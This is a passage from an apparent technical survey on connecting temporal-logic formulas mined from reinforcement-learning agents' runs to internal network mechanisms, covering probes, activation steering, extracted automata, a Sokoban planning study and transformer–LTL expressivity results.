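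Another approach has people judge traces instead of formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK, which starts with several candidate formulas, finds traces that some of them accept and others reject, and asks the user which traces are acceptable. It worked significantly better than showing users the candidates. In the user study in *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL made a median of 13 judgements to choose among nine candidates, and 8 to choose among three. Roy and Huang designed their learner for similar users. In one of their examples, it needs 16 labelled runs to find the intended formula if the user gives a hint in plain English, and 20 without the hint.

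An analyst could combine such judgements with mining, using PICK to specify the requirement and a miner to describe the agent. A program could then search for a trace that satisfies the mined formula but violates the requirement, and the user would only have to look at that trace.

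## What can formulas add to the study of a network's internals?

Almost all the methods so far use only a policy's outputs: its recorded runs, its action probabilities or, for Ghosh and Neider, a network's classifications of chosen sequences. Mechanistic interpretability instead explains a model's behaviour by the internal mechanisms that produce it, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026). Researchers study the network's weights, which are learned in training, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output. They look for *features*, directions in activation space that correspond to recognisable concepts, and *circuits*, parts of the network that carry out recognisable algorithms.

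### One formula, two mechanisms

Suppose two parcel robots work in the same building. The first robot's network has an activation that rises when the gripper closes on a parcel and stays high. While it is high, the robot steers towards the office. The second robot's network counts steps. It closes the gripper at step 12 and turns towards the office at step 13, whether or not the gripper holds anything. As long as a parcel is on the shelf, both robots satisfy F(p ∧ F o) in every run, so a miner could return this formula for both. The formula doesn't identify which mechanism produces the behaviour it describes.

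The difference matters when the shelf is empty, because the second robot will arrive at the office with no parcel. An analyst could discover this by emptying the shelf, which takes much less work than studying the network, but would first have to think of that test. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists predicting behaviour in novel situations among the field's hoped-for uses. An analyst who knew that the second robot counts steps could predict trouble with an empty shelf, a late start or a blocked corridor without testing any of them.

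### From a formula to a probe

Any LTL formula on finite traces translates into a deterministic finite automaton, as *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) explains. Such an automaton has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one and the propositions true at that step. The formula F(p ∧ F o) needs three states:

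- *No parcel yet* is the starting state. The automaton leaves it when p is true, for "done" if o is true at the same step and for "parcel taken" otherwise.
- *Parcel taken* lasts until o is true.
- *Done* lasts for the rest of the run.

A trace satisfies the formula if it ends in "done".

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [∅, p, ∅, o] | no parcel yet | parcel taken | parcel taken | done |
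| [o, ∅, p, ∅] | no parcel yet | no parcel yet | parcel taken | parcel taken |

The current state summarises everything in the past that affects whether the formula holds. If the robot delivers parcels by keeping track of its progress, its activations should contain this state. An analyst can look for it with a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the state from the activations. A program computes the correct state at every step from the trace, so nobody has to label the steps by hand. The analyst trains the probe on some runs and tests it on others.

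Accuracy alone can flatter a probe. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, uses a measure called *recovery*, which compares the probe with a guesser that always names the most common state. If the robot has no parcel yet at 60% of steps and the probe is right at 90%, then

recovery = (0.90 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75.

A good probe still doesn't prove that the network remembers the pickup. If the robot's camera shows the parcel in its basket, the robot can decide to head for the office without any memory. A second probe, trained on the raw image, would reveal this. Other policies receive the automaton's state directly as an input, which *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) describes as common for policies that follow LTL instructions, so finding the state inside such a policy would be expected.

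The probe could also be misleading for the robot that counts steps. In the robot's ordinary runs, the step number determines whether it has picked up the parcel, so a probe can predict the automaton's state from the counter. Runs with an empty shelf expose the error, because the automaton stays in "no parcel yet" while the probe switches to "parcel taken" at step 12.

### Changing the activations

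A probe shows that information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the analyst can change the activations and watch what the robot does. A linear probe supplies a direction in activation space for each state, so just after the pickup the analyst can shift the activations away from "parcel taken" and towards "no parcel yet". If the network uses this information, the robot should turn back to the shelf, and the opposite change before the pickup should send it to the office without a parcel.

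The analyst has to make the change where the two states require different actions, since in some corridors the robot would drive straight ahead in either case. Random changes of the same size serve as a control, because any large disturbance might alter the robot's route. If the robot's behavior stays the same, the network may not use the information, or it may store a second copy elsewhere.

These experiments could also help an analyst choose between formulas that fit the same traces. If changing the activations for "parcel taken" redirects the robot, then F(p ∧ F o) describes an influence on its decisions that the shorter ¬o ∧ G¬w leaves out. But a probe can't distinguish formulas whose automata always change state together, such as "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" in the original CoinRun, because both formulas produce the same labels.

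### Agents trained on a known automaton

Allchin's experiments come closest to this procedure. In each task, a sequence of symbols moves a hidden automaton from state to state. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Since Allchin knows the automaton, a program can compute the true state at each step and the best achievable success rate.

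An agent's success often did not match how well a probe could identify the state from the agent's network. In a task where the sequence had to end with 1000, the probe's accuracy was 62 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common state, yet the agent achieved only 41% of the best possible success rate. In another task, based on the checksum in product barcodes, the agent also performed badly, but the probe was only 3 points above the same baseline. Poor performance alone would not have revealed which agent lacked information about the state.

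Allchin also trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata. In 103 of them, no symbol ever merges two states. Tracking such an automaton requires something like counting, for example whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Recovery was below 0.5 for 86 of these, but LTL can't express such tasks, so a mined formula would never lead to one of these automata. The other 50 are more relevant, although LTL can't express all of them either. Recovery was below 0.5 for 20 of the 50, even though the same kind of network could learn the state when trained on it directly. An analyst who probes for a mined formula's state should therefore expect some failures.

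The effect of changing the activations depended on how the agent was trained. Allchin trained seven policies with an additional objective of predicting the true state. In these, changing the decoded state switched the agent's preferred action to the predicted one in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random changes. Five agents were trained only on reward, in a task where the sequence had to end with 101. For them, the range was 4% to 47%, compared with 4% to 7% for random changes, and in two of the five, changing the decoded state worked no better than a random change. Mining usually concerns agents trained only on reward, so these mixed results are the better guide.

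Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, report a much higher accuracy for a different kind of network. They trained a four-legged robot on LTL tasks, such as repeatedly visiting three landmarks in order while avoiding a fourth. One network, the predictor, reads the history of the run and estimates the probability that the robot will satisfy the formula. A second network outputs actions based on the current situation and the predictor's activations. A linear probe recovered the automaton's state from the predictor with more than 99% accuracy on two such tasks.

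This fits the theory behind the design. If each automaton state gives a different chance of success in the same situation, an accurate forecast has to distinguish the states. But the predictor learned from labels recording whether the robot later satisfied the formula, and an ordinary agent's network doesn't receive those labels. Brozovich and colleagues also didn't change the activations to test whether the robot's actions would change too.

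### A formula as the reward

Curry and Speranzon (2026), in *Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic*, study how using an STL formula as the reward affects a network's internal representations. Their agent moves around a small grid world, and its reward is the robustness of a formula such as F[92,165](in the green square). The network first converts each observation into an *embedding*, a list of 256 numbers. Curry and Speranzon examined the 48,500 embeddings from 250 runs of 194 steps each.

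The embeddings formed two separate clouds, one for steps inside the formula's time window and one for steps outside it. Curry and Speranzon acknowledge that this separation is unsurprising, because the square on the screen is filled in only while the window is open, which is a strong visual cue. They also found a narrow neck between the clouds, which they interpret as a bottleneck that the agent must pass through to win, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

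Each embedding depends only on the current image and the ten latest frames, so it can't record whether the agent visited the square 50 steps earlier, which the automaton for "eventually" has to track. Curry and Speranzon didn't change any embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent uses the separation.

### Automata from recurrent policies

Another approach extracts an automaton from the network without starting from a formula. It suits recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from one step to the next. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simple method that turns each hidden state the network reaches into a state of the automaton and merges hidden states that are too similar to tell apart.

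Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn a trained agent's recurrent network into a finite-state machine. They train a small network to compress the hidden state into a few units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the hidden state from them. A second small network does the same for the agent's observations. They insert both into the policy, so that all information passes through these units, and train the result further if it no longer acts like the original. Each combination of values that the hidden-state units take during play becomes a state, and a standard algorithm merges equivalent states.

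A perfect player of the video game Pong needed only three memory states and ten kinds of observation. In some games the policy made no meaningful use of its memory, and in others it made no meaningful use of its observations, much like the parcel robot that counts steps.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that merging states made the automata harder to understand, because a single state could cover game scenes that look quite different to a person. They therefore used the unmerged automata and looked for points where the next state depends on the observation. They removed all but one branch at such points and checked whether the agent still played as well.

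In all seven Atari games studied, the agent did not need any of the branching points in its automaton. One automaton for Pac-Man had 43, and it scored 3,060 with or without them. In a simulated moon landing, by contrast, 184 of 195 branching points remained after pruning, and the score still fell from 180 to 172. The Atari games were deterministic, so the same list of actions always led to the same result. A formula such as "Whenever a ghost is near, Pac-Man turns away" could therefore be true of every run of a policy that never reacts to the ghosts.

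An analyst could compare such an automaton with a mined formula by running both on the same traces. If a memory state occurs both before and after the parcel robot's pickup, it doesn't record whether the robot has taken the parcel. This comparison requires an automaton extracted from the network's hidden states. One of the two methods in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead fits an automaton to recorded observations and actions, so the result describes behaviour, as a mined formula does.

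### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The strongest evidence from changing activations comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers and no built-in model of the game.

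For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. LTL can express such facts. Let s mean that the agent steps onto the square and l that it comes from the left. The label "left" is then X(¬s U (s ∧ l)), and the label "never" is ¬X F s. Formulas can supply probes with targets that describe the agent's future, as these labels do, and with targets that summarise its past, as an automaton's state does.

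The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw picture of the board. To test whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for the first move to the activations at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

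| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random directions, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 33.7%, 29.8%, 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 31.5%, 30.9%, 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over 200 levels and five probes. The levels are rotations and reflections of 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be. The random results also differed widely between sets of directions. Even so, the probes' directions steered the agent far more reliably than the random ones. Bush and colleagues chose what to probe for by thinking about how an agent might plan in Sokoban, without mining anything from its runs.

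In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) probe language-model agents for whether each step is leading towards success. They label the steps by sampling possible continuations of the run. The probes separated successful from failing steps in two simulated environments, and preliminary attempts to push the activations towards success improved the agent's results. A formula could give the probes a much more precise target than "this step is going well", such as "the agent has edited the code and not yet tested it".

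### Transformers and temporal logic

Most language models are transformers, and a theorem links one class of transformers exactly to LTL. A transformer processes a sequence in layers, and in each layer *attention* lets every position gather information from other positions. In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) consider a simplified version in which each position attends to exactly one other, which may have to lie on a particular side. They also leave out the usual numerical encoding of positions. They prove that for every LTL formula, some transformer of this kind accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it, and that every such transformer has an equivalent formula.

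The proof uses a small programming language whose programs compute rows of zeros and ones, with one digit for each step of the trace. A program for F(p ∧ F o) could work as follows.

| Row | [∅, p, ∅, o] | [o, ∅, p, ∅] |
|---|---|---|
| A: p is true here | 0100 | 0010 |
| B: p is true here or earlier | 0111 | 0011 |
| C: o is true here, and so is B | 0001 | 0000 |
| D: C is true here or earlier | 0001 | 0000 |

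The transformer needs attention to compute rows B and D, because each requires finding an earlier position where the row above is true. The last digit of row D is the verdict. Together, B and D also give the automaton's state at each step: 0 and 0 for "no parcel yet", 1 and 0 for "parcel taken", and 1 and 1 for "done". A probe on this transformer would find the state easily.

But another transformer can compute the same formula differently. It could first mark each position where the robot reaches the office at that step or later, then check whether a pickup occurs at a marked position. This version looks ahead, so it can evaluate a complete trace but couldn't guide a robot during a run. It produces the same results with different rows, so the formula doesn't determine the mechanism even in this idealised setting.

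The theorem is even less informative about a particular trained network. Ordinary transformers use soft attention, which blends information from many positions, and Yang and colleagues state that their results do not apply to it. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) comes closer to practice by showing that soft-attention transformers with limited numerical precision can compute every formula in a restricted form of LTL. But this shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. For example, Yang and colleagues note that some soft-attention transformer can determine whether a sequence contains an odd number of a given symbol, but that transformers fail to learn this in practice.

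### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have traced a formula mined from an agent's runs to a confirmed mechanism inside the agent's network. The closest studies each cover part of this process.

| Study | Source of the formula or labels | Found in the network? | Effect of changing the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allchin | automaton that defines the task | in some agents | clear for agents also trained on the state, mixed for others |
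| Brozovich and colleagues | formula that defines the task | yes, in the predictor | not tested |
| Curry and Speranzon | formula used as the reward | a visible cue for its time window | not tested |
| Bush and colleagues | concepts chosen by hand | yes | agent follows the changed plan |

Allchin learned some automata from data, including seven from business and hospital records, but used them as new tasks for agents. The missing experiment is to learn an automaton from an agent's own behaviour. The methods for this exist, at least for small environments. A parcel robot with a closed compartment would be a suitable test, because its camera couldn't show whether it had already collected the parcel. The time of the pickup would have to vary, so that the robot couldn't count steps instead of remembering the pickup.

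A failed probe would be hard to interpret, because the network might produce the behaviour without tracking the formula's state, or it might store the state in a form that a linear probe can't read. Allchin checked the second possibility by repeating the analysis with a more flexible probe, which still failed to recover the state for 103 of the 106 automata on which the linear probe had failed.
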